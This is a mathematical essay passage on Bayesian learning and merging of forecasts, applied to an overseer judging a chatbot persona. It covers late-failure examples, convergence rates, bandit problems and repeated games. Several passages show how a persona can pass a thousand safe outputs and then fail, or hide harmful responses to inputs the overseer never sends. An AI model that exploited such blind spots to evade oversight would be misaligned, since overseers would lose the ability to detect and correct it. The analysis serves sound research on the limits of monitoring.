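The test changes when both personas sometimes output B. Shizuo Kakutani found the general criterion in 1948 for processes whose steps are independent, and QuantEcon uses it to work out when forecasts merge. For two personas that output B at step $t$ with probabilities $p_t$ and $q_t$, it involves the quantity

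$$\rho_t=\sqrt{p_t\,q_t}+\sqrt{(1-p_t)(1-q_t)}$$

which is 1 if the two probabilities are equal and smaller otherwise. Suppose both personas give both outputs a positive probability at every step. If the shortfalls $1-\rho_t$ have a finite sum, each persona keeps some weight forever, whichever of them is true. If the sum is infinite, the weight of the false persona goes to zero.

Suppose one persona outputs B with probability 1/2 and the other with probability $1/2+1/(t+2)$. The gap shrinks about as slowly as the gap between L and S, but here the observer never learns which persona is producing the text. Near 1/2, the shortfall is about half the square of the gap, and the squares have a finite sum. When one probability is zero, as it is for L, the shortfall is about half the gap. It is larger in that case because a single B rules out L, whereas an output that both personas often produce barely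 changes the odds.

### When the observer must identify the persona

Mutual singularity is the general condition under which a rival has to lose all its weight. Two personas are mutually singular if some event has probability one under one of them and zero under the other. For L and S, one such event is that a B eventually appears. L and F have no such event, because F produces L's only possible sequence with probability 1/2.

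If two personas are mutually singular, the distance $D_n$ between their futures stays at 1 after any finite record, because conditioning on the record leaves probabilities of zero and one unchanged. The error can then go to zero only if the rival's weight does. If the personas are not mutually singular, the rival keeps some weight forever with positive probability.

Coins with different biases are mutually singular because, by the law of large numbers, the long-run fraction of heads equals the bias. The same is true of personas whose outputs are independent draws from different fixed distributions, so an observer with a countable list of such personas always identifies the true one.

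Doob's consistency theorem (1949) extends this to a continuum of such personas, each labelled by a parameter $\theta$, apart from the exceptions with prior probability zero already mentioned. Unless the true $\theta$ is one of these exceptions, the posterior weight of the parameters within any positive distance of it tends to one. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof.

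The proof uses the fact that the output frequencies in an infinite record determine $\theta$. The observer's weight on any set of parameters is a martingale that converges to the weight someone with the infinite record would give the set. That weight is one if the set contains the true $\theta$ and zero if it doesn't. Miller notes that the hardest step is showing that the rule for reading $\theta$ off the record is regular enough for probability theory to handle.

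Critics object that the guarantee depends too much on the prior. An observer who gives all the weight to one parameter satisfies the theorem but will never learn any other value. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the exceptions very few when the family has finitely many parameters. But he concedes that one can't tell whether the theorem covers any given parameter. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls this a major drawback of Doob's approach.

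An observer with a countable list of personas doesn't have this problem. Every persona on the list has positive prior probability, so a set with prior probability zero contains none of them.

However, a chatbot's outputs aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives the general condition for Doob's conclusion. Each parameter must have its own set of infinite records, the record it produces must fall in that set with probability one, and no two sets may overlap. For a countable list of personas, it is enough that every two are mutually singular. L and F fail this requirement because both can produce endless A's.

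In another of the paper's examples, an experimenter fixes the inputs $x_1,x_2,\dots$ in advance, and the output at step $i$ is $\beta x_i$ plus standard normal noise. The observer wants to learn the slope $\beta$. If the squares of the inputs have a finite sum, no two slopes give mutually singular distributions over the outputs, and the observer never learns the true slope.

With $x_i=1/i$, for example, the squares add up to about 1.64, so the whole infinite record gives less information about $\beta$ than two observations at $x=1$. But $\beta x_i$ also goes to zero, so all slopes give nearly the same forecast for late outputs. Not knowing the slope therefore doesn't hurt the observer's late forecasts, as long as the inputs keep shrinking.

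### Knowing the persona without better forecasts

Doob's theorem is about the parameter, and a posterior that converges to the true parameter does not always produce good forecasts. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014) show this in *Learning the ergodic decomposition* with a fair-coin example from Jackson and colleagues. We can treat each possible infinite sequence of tosses as a separate persona, a script that fixes every toss in advance. Tossing the coin is then equivalent to reading from a script picked at random at the start.

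After $n$ tosses, the observer has eliminated every script that disagrees with the record. The remaining scripts all match the true one on the first $n$ tosses, so as $n$ grows the posterior converges to the true script in Doob's sense. But half of the remaining probability is always on scripts in which the next toss is heads, so the observer keeps forecasting heads with probability 1/2, while the true script gives heads probability 0 or 1.

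This doesn't contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because each individual script has prior weight zero. Identification here requires the true persona's weight to tend to one. When that happens, the forecasts must become accurate, because their error can't exceed the total weight of the other personas.

### Is there such a thing as the true persona?

A fair coin and a randomly chosen script give every sequence of tosses the same probability, so no record of tosses can provide evidence about whether the coin or the script is the true persona.

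Suppose persona X makes a hidden choice at the start, becoming L with probability 3/4 and W with probability 1/4, and persona Y does the same with the probabilities reversed. An observer who gives X and Y equal weight and one who gives L and W equal weight both have a mixture that is half L and half W, so their forecasts are always identical.

But their posterior weights differ. As A's keep arriving, L's weight rises towards one, while X's weight never exceeds 3/4. One observer gradually identifies the persona and the other never will, although both saw the same outputs and make the same forecasts. Replacing 3/4 with other numbers gives infinitely many more lists with the same mixture. The forecasts depend only on the mixture, but whether the observer identifies the persona depends on how the list divides the mixture into personas.

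If a language model's probabilities equal a weighted average of the probabilities that certain characters would give, they also equal many other weighted averages of other characters' probabilities. This is a problem for the idea that the model's output is a blend of simulated characters. Claiming that the model simulates one particular set of characters is arbitrary without a reason to prefer that set, and trivial if any set will do.

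Jackson and colleagues look for a natural way to divide a process into components, and propose two requirements. One is that the components are learnable, meaning that an observer who starts with only the mixture eventually forecasts the near future as well as someone who was told which component was generating the process. This requirement stops the division from being too fine.

The other requirement is that each component follows a pattern, so that early outputs don't help someone who already knows the component forecast the distant future. This stops the division from being too coarse but still lets a component react to its recent outputs. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999) call such components "sufficient for prediction" in the published version of *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*.

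Their main illustration is a coin whose bias someone draws at random from the numbers between 0 and 1:

| How to divide up the tosses | Learnable? | Follows a pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| A single component | Yes | No |
| Two components, biases below 1/2 and biases above 1/2 | Yes | No |
| One component for each bias | Yes | Yes |
| One component for each infinite sequence | No | Yes |

The single component follows no pattern because a long run of heads at the start suggests a high bias, which makes heads more likely at every later toss. Only the division by bias meets both requirements, and most people would also think of it first.

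Jackson and colleagues prove that such a division exists if the process is asymptotically mixing, meaning that after enough observation, a few more outputs hardly change the forecast of events far enough ahead. Early events may have permanent effects, as the choice of a coin does, but events with permanent effects can't keep occurring forever. Bruno de Finetti had shown earlier that if the order of the outputs doesn't affect their probability, the process is a mixture of processes that each draw independently from a fixed distribution. Asymptotic mixing is a weaker condition that lets a component's outputs depend on earlier ones.

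The division is also unique if we treat components as the same when they give the same probabilities to far-off events. The two coins that differ only on the first toss therefore count as one component.

Jackson and colleagues construct the division using tail events, which do not depend on any finite stretch of outputs. For example, "B occurs infinitely often" is a tail event. It has probability one under S and zero under both L and F, so the construction separates L from S but treats L and F as one component. Al-Najjar and Shmaya point out that the original proof assumed one step without proving it, and Patrizia Berti and Pietro Rigo later proved that step.

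Merging F and L makes sense for someone interested in long-run patterns. But at the start, F has an even chance of outputting a B at some point, while L has no chance of doing so. An observer therefore has good reason to distinguish them if a single B would be a disaster. The definitions also concern infinite sequences, so they don't determine which characters are present in one short conversation.

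### When there is always more to learn

Some processes cannot be divided in this way. In one of Jackson and colleagues' examples, each toss uses one of infinitely many coins with unrelated biases. Every coin keeps coming up, but new ones also keep appearing. The biases are clear patterns, but the observer can't learn about new coins from tosses of old ones, and so never has enough information to forecast as well as someone who knows every bias. A chatbot persona with a separate, unrelated habit for every topic would pose the same problem if users kept raising new topics.

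Al-Najjar and Shmaya found that a process can fail the mixing condition even if its statistical pattern stays the same over time. In their example, war breaks out in each period with probability 1/2. In peacetime the economy is either good or bad, depending only on the number of peaceful periods since the last war. The observer doesn't know the rule that links this number to the economy and considers every possible rule equally likely, so each one has prior weight zero.

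Whenever peace lasts for a number of periods that the observer has seen before, the observer forecasts as well as someone who knows the rule. But when peace could now last longer than ever before, the observer gives probability 1/2 to war and 1/4 to each state of the economy, whereas someone who knows the rule gives 1/2 to war and 1/2 to the correct state. The error is then 1/4, and errors of this size never stop because a longer peace will always come.

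These errors become rare. The longest peace grows roughly with the base-2 logarithm of the number of periods, so the observer makes only about twenty such errors in the first million. Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove that the errors also become rare for all stationary processes with finitely many possible outputs. If the components correspond to different long-run frequencies, the forecasts are inaccurate on an ever smaller fraction of occasions.

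## How fast is convergence, and can a late failure still surprise the observer?

In Al-Najjar and Shmaya's example of war and peace, the observer's errors become rare but never stop, because each possible rule has prior weight zero. If the true persona instead has a positive prior weight $w$, the expected total of the errors over the whole future is finite. Ray Solomonoff proved this in 1978 for a forecaster who considers every computable probability distribution over binary sequences. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the result to any countable list of distributions and any finite number of possible outputs.

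### A limit on the total error

The proof measures the error of each forecast by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's true probability and its forecast probability, averaged over the outputs that the true persona might produce:

$$\kappa_t=\sum_y P(y\mid h_t,x_t)\,\ln\frac{P(y\mid h_t,x_t)}{M(y\mid h_t,x_t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the forecast is exactly right, and it has no upper limit.

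Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios inside them. Along a given record, the one-step ratios multiply to $P(h)/M(h)$, which is the ratio $Z_n$ from the proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. That ratio never exceeds $1/w$. Averaging over the records that the true persona could produce gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\kappa_t\Bigr]=\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\ln Z_n\bigr]\le\ln\frac1w$$

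The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the bound covers the infinite future.

Suppose L is the true persona and L and W have equal prior weights. The observer forecasts A with probability 3/4, then 5/6, then 9/10, so the errors are $\ln\frac43$, $\ln\frac65$, $\ln\frac{10}9$ and so on. Their sum approaches $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which is the bound for $w=1/2$.

If $w=0.01$, the bound is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence at each step is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Each step with a total variation error of 0.1 or more therefore adds at least 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most 4.6/0.02, or about 230.

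Because the bound is logarithmic, a much smaller prior weight raises it only moderately. A weight of one in a million raises the 230 to about 690. For the list of all networks with eight billion 16-bit parameters, the figure is about 4.4 trillion. For forecasts of the next $h$ outputs instead of one, the bound on the total is $h$ times as large. Hutter notes that no explicit bound exists for forecasts of the whole future.

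The bound can also be far too pessimistic. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the example of a source that repeats one random-looking 512 by 512 pixel image forever. Specifying the image takes about six million bits, so the bound allows for about six million errors. Yet any sensible forecaster would expect the same image again after seeing it a few times.

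When every persona is deterministic, the logarithm comes from repeatedly halving the remaining weight. Suppose the observer always guesses the output with the most weight behind it. Each wrong guess eliminates personas that held at least half of the remaining weight. The true persona is never eliminated, so the observer makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ wrong guesses, which means at most six when $w=0.01$.

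An observer who follows only the persona with the highest posterior weight can do much worse. In Hutter's deterministic example, this observer may have to discard every persona ranked above the true one, making one error for each. If the true persona is ranked hundredth, that is 99 errors. A Bayesian who gives the persona ranked $i$ a weight proportional to $1/i^2$ makes about 13. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* confirms that this exponential gap can also occur when the outputs are random.

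Even someone who knows a random persona guesses wrong sometimes. If that person expects 1,000 wrong guesses, Hutter's error bound implies that an observer with $w=0.01$ should expect at most about 140 more.

All these figures for random personas are averages, and an unlucky record can be worse. If W is the true persona and happens to output ten A's, the next forecast alone has a divergence of about 3.1, although the expected total is at most 0.69. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) uses the same pair of personas to show that such large totals are unavoidable. It also gives bounds that hold with high probability. For $w=0.01$, one of them implies that, with probability at least 95%, at most about 1,060 steps have an error of 0.1 or more.

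### A failure after a thousand safe outputs

None of these bounds limits how late an error can come. Suppose A is a safe output and B is a failure. The observer puts half of the prior on L, which never fails. The other half is on the personas $C_0, C_1, C_2,\dots$, where $C_t$ produces exactly $t$ safe outputs and then fails at every later step. The prior weight of $C_t$ is

$$\frac{1}{2(t+1)(t+2)}=\frac12\left(\frac1{t+1}-\frac1{t+2}\right)$$

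When we add these weights, all the terms cancel except the first, so they sum to 1/2.

After $n$ safe outputs, the record has eliminated every persona that would have failed by then. L still has its original 1/2, and the remaining $C_t$ have $1/(2(n+1))$ between them. Rescaling these gives

$$\Pr(\text{any future failure})=\frac1{n+2},\qquad \Pr(\text{failure at the next step})=\frac1{(n+2)^2}$$

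| Safe outputs so far | Any future failure | Failure at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| 100 | 1/102 | 1/10,404 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,002 | 1/1,004,004 |

After 1,000 safe outputs, the observer gives a probability of about 0.1% to any future failure and about one in a million to a failure at the next step. (Until the first failure, these next-step forecasts are the same as those of someone who is certain that the persona is F, the fast-fading persona.)

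Now suppose the true persona is $C_{1000}$. The forecasts have improved at each of the previous thousand steps, but the next output is a B, and the forecast is wrong by almost 1, the largest possible error. Only $C_{1000}$ fits the new record, so its weight jumps from one in a million to 1, and every later forecast is exactly right. That accuracy is little help if the failure has already done irreversible harm.

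This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The distance between the forecasts of the whole future does go to zero, but only after the failure. Before then, it was always close to 1, because the observer never assigned a probability of more than about one in a million to the first failure coming exactly when it did. Only the forecasts of the next output, or the next few, were close.

The late failure is also consistent with the bound on the total error. The prior weight of $C_{1000}$ is 1/2,006,004, so the bound is about 14.5. The first thousand forecasts contribute 0.69 to the total, the forecast just before the failure contributes 13.8 (95%), and the rest contribute nothing, so the total equals the bound.

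The evidence didn't mislead the observer either. Every safe output was certain under both $C_{1000}$ and L, so the posterior weight of $C_{1000}$ doubled before the failure, but it was still tiny because its prior weight was tiny.

A late surprise about the whole future can happen even when the prior weight isn't small. Hutter considers a list of only two sequences, one with 1's forever and one with $n$ 1's followed by 0's forever. If each has prior weight 1/2, the observer's whole-future error stays at 1/2 for $n$ steps, and $n$ can be as large as we like.

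The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit. For each persona on the list, with probability one, there is a step after which the forecasts stay within 0.1 of the truth. For $C_t$, this is the step after its first failure. A guarantee at a given time would need a single step that works for every persona on the list, but no such step exists here, because whichever step we choose, some $C_t$ fails later.

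### How fast do players learn?

Economists have studied the speed of learning in games that players repeat forever, where each player updates beliefs about the others' strategies after every round. Alvaro Sandroni looked for conditions under which the players' predictions quickly become accurate in a 1997 working paper, *The speed of rational learning*. (Trigger strategies, which change behaviour after a particular move, raise the further problem that a player may never make that move.)

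Sandroni and Rann Smorodinsky prove in their published paper *The speed of rational learning* that, under absolute continuity, the error in short-term forecasts falls at the rate $1/\sqrt t$ "with density one", meaning on all but a vanishing fraction of steps. They also show that the rate is sharp, so no faster one holds in general.

For a countable list, the square root arises because the finite total implies that the squared one-step errors have a finite sum. Each step $t$ with an error above $1/\sqrt t$ adds more than $1/t$ to that sum. If such steps made up a lasting share of all steps, the sum would be infinite, just as $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ is, so their share must shrink to zero.

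*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a faster rate for deterministic sequences, with an error below $1/t$ on all but a vanishing fraction of steps. It concludes that convergence is fast in practice if the sequence isn't too complex. The late-failure example also fits this rate, because if $C_{1000}$ is the true persona, the error is below $1/t$ at every step except step 1,001, when the model first fails. A rate that allows rare exceptions is good evidence about average accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a single bad output.

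Convergence rates are more definite for particular families of personas. For the sceptic and the optimist who watch a coin with bias 0.65, QuantEcon calculates that the expected distance between their forecasts of the whole future is about $5.85/\sqrt n$ after $n$ flips, when $n$ is large. It is 0.18 after 1,000 flips and 0.06 after 10,000.

The rate also depends on the coin. QuantEcon drew 80 coins from the sceptic's prior and simulated 2,000 flips of each. The distance had fallen below 0.30 for only 14% of the coins after 500 flips, and for 68% after 2,000. The five slowest coins landed heads less than 0.4% of the time. The optimist's prior gives very little weight to such coins, so the optimist needs many flips before giving them much probability. The same would happen with an observer whose prior gives little weight to very rare failures.

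Solomonoff's forecaster includes every computable distribution in its list, and Chernov and colleagues point out that nothing useful can be said about its accuracy at a particular time. Researchers who study such forecasters therefore usually work with the total error over time. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies predictors that learn to approximate Solomonoff's, still uses cumulative squared error as its main criterion.

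### Can the observer tell when the forecasts have converged?

Suppose the observer wants a rule for when to declare, from the record alone, that the next forecast is within 0.1 of the truth. If L is the true persona, a useful rule must eventually permit this declaration, say after $n$ safe outputs. But $C_n$ produces the same $n$ outputs, so the observer would make the same declaration just before $C_n$ fails, when the forecast is wrong by almost 1. Any rule that uses only the record, Bayesian or not, therefore either never permits the declaration when L is true or permits a false one for some persona on the list.

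The bound on the total error leads to the same difficulty. Lattimore and colleagues note that it applies again after any record, with the true persona's posterior weight replacing its prior weight. After the same record of 1,000 safe outputs, the remaining error is about 0.001 if the persona is L and 13.8 if it is $C_{1000}$.

The observer can still legitimately say that $C_{1000}$ has a probability of one in a million, but that probability depends on the prior as well as the data. Someone who began with 99% of the weight on $C_{1000}$ and 1% on L would see the same data and be 99% sure of a failure at the next step.

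Lattimore and colleagues construct error bounds that an observer can calculate from the record. Their method keeps every persona that is still plausible given the record and finds the largest difference between any of their forecasts and the mixture forecast. If that difference is too large, the forecaster outputs "don't know". For a finite list of personas with equal weights, they prove that, with high probability, every forecast it does give is within the permitted error.

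When failures can come late, this caution leads to many unnecessary "don't know" answers. Suppose there are 1,001 equally weighted personas, L and $C_0$ to $C_{999}$, where L is the true persona and one of the remaining C personas fails at each of the first 1,000 steps. A forecaster who tolerates only errors below 0.1 would answer "don't know" at all 1,000 steps, although the mixture forecast would be off by 0.1 or more at only nine of them. Lattimore and colleagues observe that their method does worst when only one persona at a time differs from the mixture, as happens here.

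If the list is infinite, the observer also needs a positive minimum for the true persona's prior weight to use the method, and usually doesn't know one. The weights of the $C_t$ fall towards zero, so no positive minimum holds for all of them.

### More weight on late failures

The observer in the example arguably had a bad prior. The weights of the $C_t$ fell off quickly, so a thousand safe outputs removed nearly all the suspicion. An observer who takes late failures more seriously can put more weight on the $C_t$ with large $t$ and stay suspicious for longer.

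The next table compares three priors. Each puts half its weight on L and half on the $C_t$, but they differ in how much of the weight on the $C_t$ goes to personas that produce at least $n$ safe outputs.

| Share of the failing half that lasts $n$ outputs | Any future failure, after 1,000 safe outputs | Failure at the next step | Safe outputs until "any future failure" drops below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
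| $1/(n+1)$ | 0.1% | 1 in 1,004,004 | 99 |
| $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ | 3.1% | about 1 in 65,000 | 9,801 |
| $1/(1+\ln(n+1))$ | 11% | about 1 in 71,000 | more than $10^{42}$ |

The observer's probability of some future failure does fall much more slowly with the second and third priors. If $C_{1000}$ is the true persona, this is an advantage, because an observer who still assigns 11% probability to a failure has a reason to keep checking the outputs. But if L is the true persona, every check is a response to a false alarm. An observer who checks whenever the probability of any future failure is at least 1% would stop after 99 outputs with the first prior, after 9,801 with the second, and in practice never with the third.

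The next-step warning improves much less. It is still below one in 60,000 with either of the heavier priors, so a failure at that step would be almost as surprising as before. No prior that keeps half its weight on L can do much better, because of the bound on the total error. If L is the true persona, a forecast that gives probability $q$ to a failure adds at least $q$ to the total error. These probabilities therefore add up to at most $\ln 2$ over the whole future, and fewer than 70 forecasts can give a failure a probability of 1% or more. The observer can choose when to give those warnings, but must know roughly when a failure is likely to choose well.

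To keep assigning a 1% probability to failure at the next output throughout a thousand safe outputs, the observer must start with much less confidence in L. The observer's initial probability that all thousand outputs will be safe would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, and L's prior weight could be no larger than that. The observer would therefore have to begin almost certain that the model will fail within its first thousand outputs.

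## What changes when the observer's own choices shape what is seen?

So far the observer has only watched inputs arrive, with no reason to prefer one to another. But someone who oversees a chatbot usually chooses at least some of the inputs based on earlier outputs. The overseer's beliefs then influence which outputs appear, and those outputs are the only evidence for or against the beliefs. Economists encountered the same loop in the theory of repeated games, where *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applied the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to players who try to forecast each other.

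### Two players with private beliefs

Two players play a game for infinitely many rounds. In each round, they choose actions simultaneously, see each other's choice, and receive payoffs that depend on both actions. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every history, so it is the same kind of object as a persona.

Each player knows their own payoffs, but need not know the other's payoffs or strategy. Instead, each has a prior over the other's strategies and updates it by Bayes' rule. The players also discount the future. A player with discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, values the payoffs $u_1,u_2,\dots$ at

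$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t-1}u_t$$

which is a weighted average that gives early rounds more weight. A best reply is a strategy that makes the expected value of this average as high as possible, given the player's belief about the opponent. Kalai and Lehrer assume that both players choose best replies.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategy the other actually uses. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The players need not start near an equilibrium, since their beliefs about each other may be badly wrong.

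Kalai and Lehrer prove that if the true probabilities of play are absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs, both players come to forecast the rest of the game accurately. A grain of truth in those beliefs is enough to satisfy this condition. They also prove that, under the same condition, if both players choose best replies to their beliefs, then for any ε > 0 their play eventually comes within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

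The first step of the proof is the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. A player knows their own strategy, so their belief about the opponent assigns a probability to every possible course of the game. By the theorem, these probabilities merge with the true ones.

The second step combines the accurate forecasts with the best replies. After enough rounds, each player chooses a best reply to a belief that is nearly right about everything likely to happen. Kalai and Lehrer call this a subjective equilibrium. It isn't yet a Nash equilibrium, because a best reply also depends on how the opponent would respond to moves the player decides not to make, and the player may be wrong about those responses.

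The third step constructs a Nash equilibrium with nearly the same play. Suppose for simplicity that the forecasts are exactly right on the observed path. We change player 2's strategy so that if player 1 leaves that path, player 2 responds as player 1 believed they would. Player 1's belief is then true in every case that matters to player 1's choice, so player 1's strategy is a best reply to the changed strategy. We then do the same with the roles reversed. These changes affect only histories that never occur, so the play stays the same.

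When the forecasts are only nearly right, a continuity argument gives an equilibrium with nearly the same play. Discounting helps because rounds in the far future barely affect the payoffs. But with three or more players, two may hold different wrong beliefs about how the third would respond, and no rewriting of the third player's strategy can make both beliefs true.

### A player who never finds out

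Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player's strategy has a date, which can be "never". The player cooperates until that date and defects from then on, but starts defecting permanently before then if the other player defects first.

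In this illustration, both discount factors are 1/2. Player 1 believes that player 2's date is round 4 with probability 1/2, round 10 with probability 1/4, and never with probability 1/4. The actual date is round 10. The table gives the value of several dates that player 1 might choose.

| Player 1's date | Value player 1 expects | Value against the real opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
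| Round 2 | 2.750 | 2.750 |
| Round 3 | 2.875 | 2.875 |
| Round 4 | 2.844 | 2.938 |
| Round 9 | 2.843 | 2.998 |
| Never | 2.843 | 2.995 |

Player 1 wants to defect just before player 2 does and thinks player 2 is most likely to start defecting in round 4, so player 1's best reply is to defect in round 3. Player 2 cooperates in that round, sees the defection, and defects from round 4 onwards.

Player 2 would have done exactly this with any of the three dates, so player 1 learns nothing about the date, and the weights remain 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 forever. Yet player 1's forecasts were right in every round, including the first. The only mistaken forecast, which player 1 never gets to check, was that player 2 would defect in round 4 with probability 1/2 if player 1 kept cooperating. That mistake lowered the value of the game from 2.998 to 2.875.

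Suppose player 2 initially gave 99% probability to player 1's date being round 11 and 1% to round 3, so player 2's best reply was round 10. Player 1's defection in round 3 surprises player 2 but immediately reveals player 1's date, and the probability player 2 gives to round 3 jumps to one. The player who defects first, however, never identifies the opponent's strategy. From round 4 on, both forecast correctly, and they play as in a Nash equilibrium in which everyone always defects.

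The difference between L and F, the two personas left unidentified earlier, faded by itself. Here the dates would have led to different behaviour in round 4, but player 1's own defection prevented that behaviour.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) studies when such mistakes can last. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player chooses a best reply to their beliefs, which are correct along the path of play but may be wrong about anything off it. The players can repeat the equilibrium indefinitely without seeing a move that contradicts their beliefs.

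Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium is much the same idea, but it allows small errors. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) describes an approximate version in which each player knows their own strategy, believes they could gain at most a small amount by changing it, and assigns nearly the true probabilities to the course of play.

A single decision-maker can get stuck in the same way. In 1974 Michael Rothschild analysed a shop that doesn't know how customers will respond to two prices. Trying a price costs money if it is the worse one, so even a shop that experiments optimally may settle forever on the less profitable price. Economists call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine.

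Suppose that in each round, a gambler can either take a certain 50 cents or pull the lever of a machine that pays a dollar or nothing. The machine is either good, paying with probability 3/4, or bad, paying with probability 1/4, and the gambler at first considers these equally likely. Each win multiplies the odds that the machine is good by three, and each loss divides them by three.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to keep pulling until losses exceed wins by two, and then take the 50 cents forever. At that point, the odds are nine to one against the machine being good, and another pull has an expected payoff of 30 cents. But a good machine will also reach that point with probability $(1/3)^2=1/9$. The gambler then takes 50 cents a round instead of an average of 75, and never finds out. All later forecasts are correct, because they concern only the certain 50 cents.

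Neither example contradicts the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which guarantees accurate forecasts only of what actually happens, including the observer's own choices. To learn what would have happened otherwise, the observer must sometimes choose an action that currently looks worse than the best one available. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that an optimal Bayesian agent may explore too little for this reason, especially when one wrong action can cause a permanent loss.

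One remedy they consider is Thompson sampling, where the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its posterior weight and acts for a while as if it were true. A gambler who drew a hypothesis before each pull would at first return to the rejected machine about one time in ten, and would eventually learn what it is. Each of those pulls costs only 20 cents on average. If the untried action could do irreversible harm, Thompson sampling might be worse than remaining ignorant.

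### An overseer and a persona

Suppose one player is an overseer who chooses inputs and the other is a persona that chooses outputs. The persona moves second in each exchange, but the first result still holds because the overseer can forecast the output after choosing the input. The overseer doesn't need to know the persona's goals, or whether it has any. If the persona's rule has positive prior weight and the overseer's choices depend only on the history, the forecasts merge.

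The second result requires much more of the persona. It must have stable payoffs, its beliefs about the overseer must contain a grain of truth, and its outputs must be best replies to those beliefs. A persona that is merely courteous or rude meets none of these conditions. Even if the persona fails them, the overseer will eventually get about the results that the overseer expects. As with the gambler, these may be much worse than what some untried input would bring.

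Even if the persona meets the conditions, play near a Nash equilibrium may be bad for everyone. Two players who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing alone, but each gets 1 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that its convergence theorem doesn't imply that two Thompson samplers will learn to cooperate. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance. If a persona gains from harmful outputs that the overseer can't reduce by changing the inputs, those outputs are part of the equilibrium.

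The third step of the proof also calls for caution, because it constructs an equilibrium with nearly the same play as the real game by replacing what the players would really do off the path with what their opponents believe they would do. The theorem would therefore still hold if the persona's real response to an input that the overseer never sends were disastrous. And if play need only come within ε of an equilibrium, a catastrophic output can have a probability of up to ε even if it never occurs in the equilibrium.

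Governments face a similar problem when they set economic policy. The Lucas critique warns that patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people will respond to the change. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, trace both this warning and self-confirming equilibrium to false beliefs about off-path play, which they call "superstitions". Such a belief can lead a government to try a new policy, and the results then expose the mistake. It can also deter the government from trying one, and then the belief survives. Similarly, an overseer who wrongly thinks an untried input is safe will discover the mistake by sending it, possibly causing serious harm. If the overseer wrongly thinks the input is dangerous, they may never send it and so never discover the mistake.

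### Can both players have a grain of truth?

A passive observer only needed a long enough list of personas to have a grain of truth. This condition is harder to meet when both sides forecast and optimise. Player 1's list must include player 2's strategy, which is a best reply to player 2's beliefs about player 1, but player 1's own strategy depends on the list. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably rich set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face.

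The prisoner's dilemma with dates has this property, since a player who believes that the opponent has a date does best by choosing a date as well. Leike and colleagues point out that the property is fragile. If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, some best replies fall outside the set. For example, a patient player who has defected might want to cooperate again in case the opponent is willing to resume cooperation, but no strategy with a date cooperates again after defecting.

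Adding every conceivable strategy doesn't work either, because no player can learn to forecast all of them. Nachbar (1996) observes in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that for any forecasting method, there is an opponent who always takes whichever of two actions the method assigns the lower probability. Against this opponent, the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 every time.

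Nachbar therefore asks whether a more modest set could work. He wants players to be able to learn any strategies in the set and to have a best reply within it. The set must also be "neutral", so that nobody can hand-pick strategies to produce an equilibrium. Roughly, a neutral set treats the players alike, doesn't depend on the payoffs, and includes simple variants of any strategy it contains. He proves that in many games, no neutral set meets both requirements if the players are impatient enough. In some games, including matching pennies, this holds however patient they are.

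In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they don't. Suppose each player gives some weight to the other always playing heads, always playing tails, or tossing a fair coin each time. An optimal plan for player 1 is then to copy player 2's first move forever, because this wins every later round against either constant strategy and does as well as any other plan against the fair coin. By the same reasoning, player 2 can play the opposite of player 1's first move forever.

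If both show heads in the first round, player 1 keeps playing heads and player 2 switches to tails for good. Player 1 has then seen heads followed by tails, which only the fair coin on player 1's list could produce. So player 1 forecasts heads with probability 1/2 in every later round, while player 2 plays tails with certainty, and player 1 loses every time. In each of the other three possible openings, one player is also permanently wrong, and in two of them it is player 2. Each player considered a reasonable list of strategies and chose a best reply, which put each player's own strategy outside the other's list. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) describes this as the general pattern, where each player adopts a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

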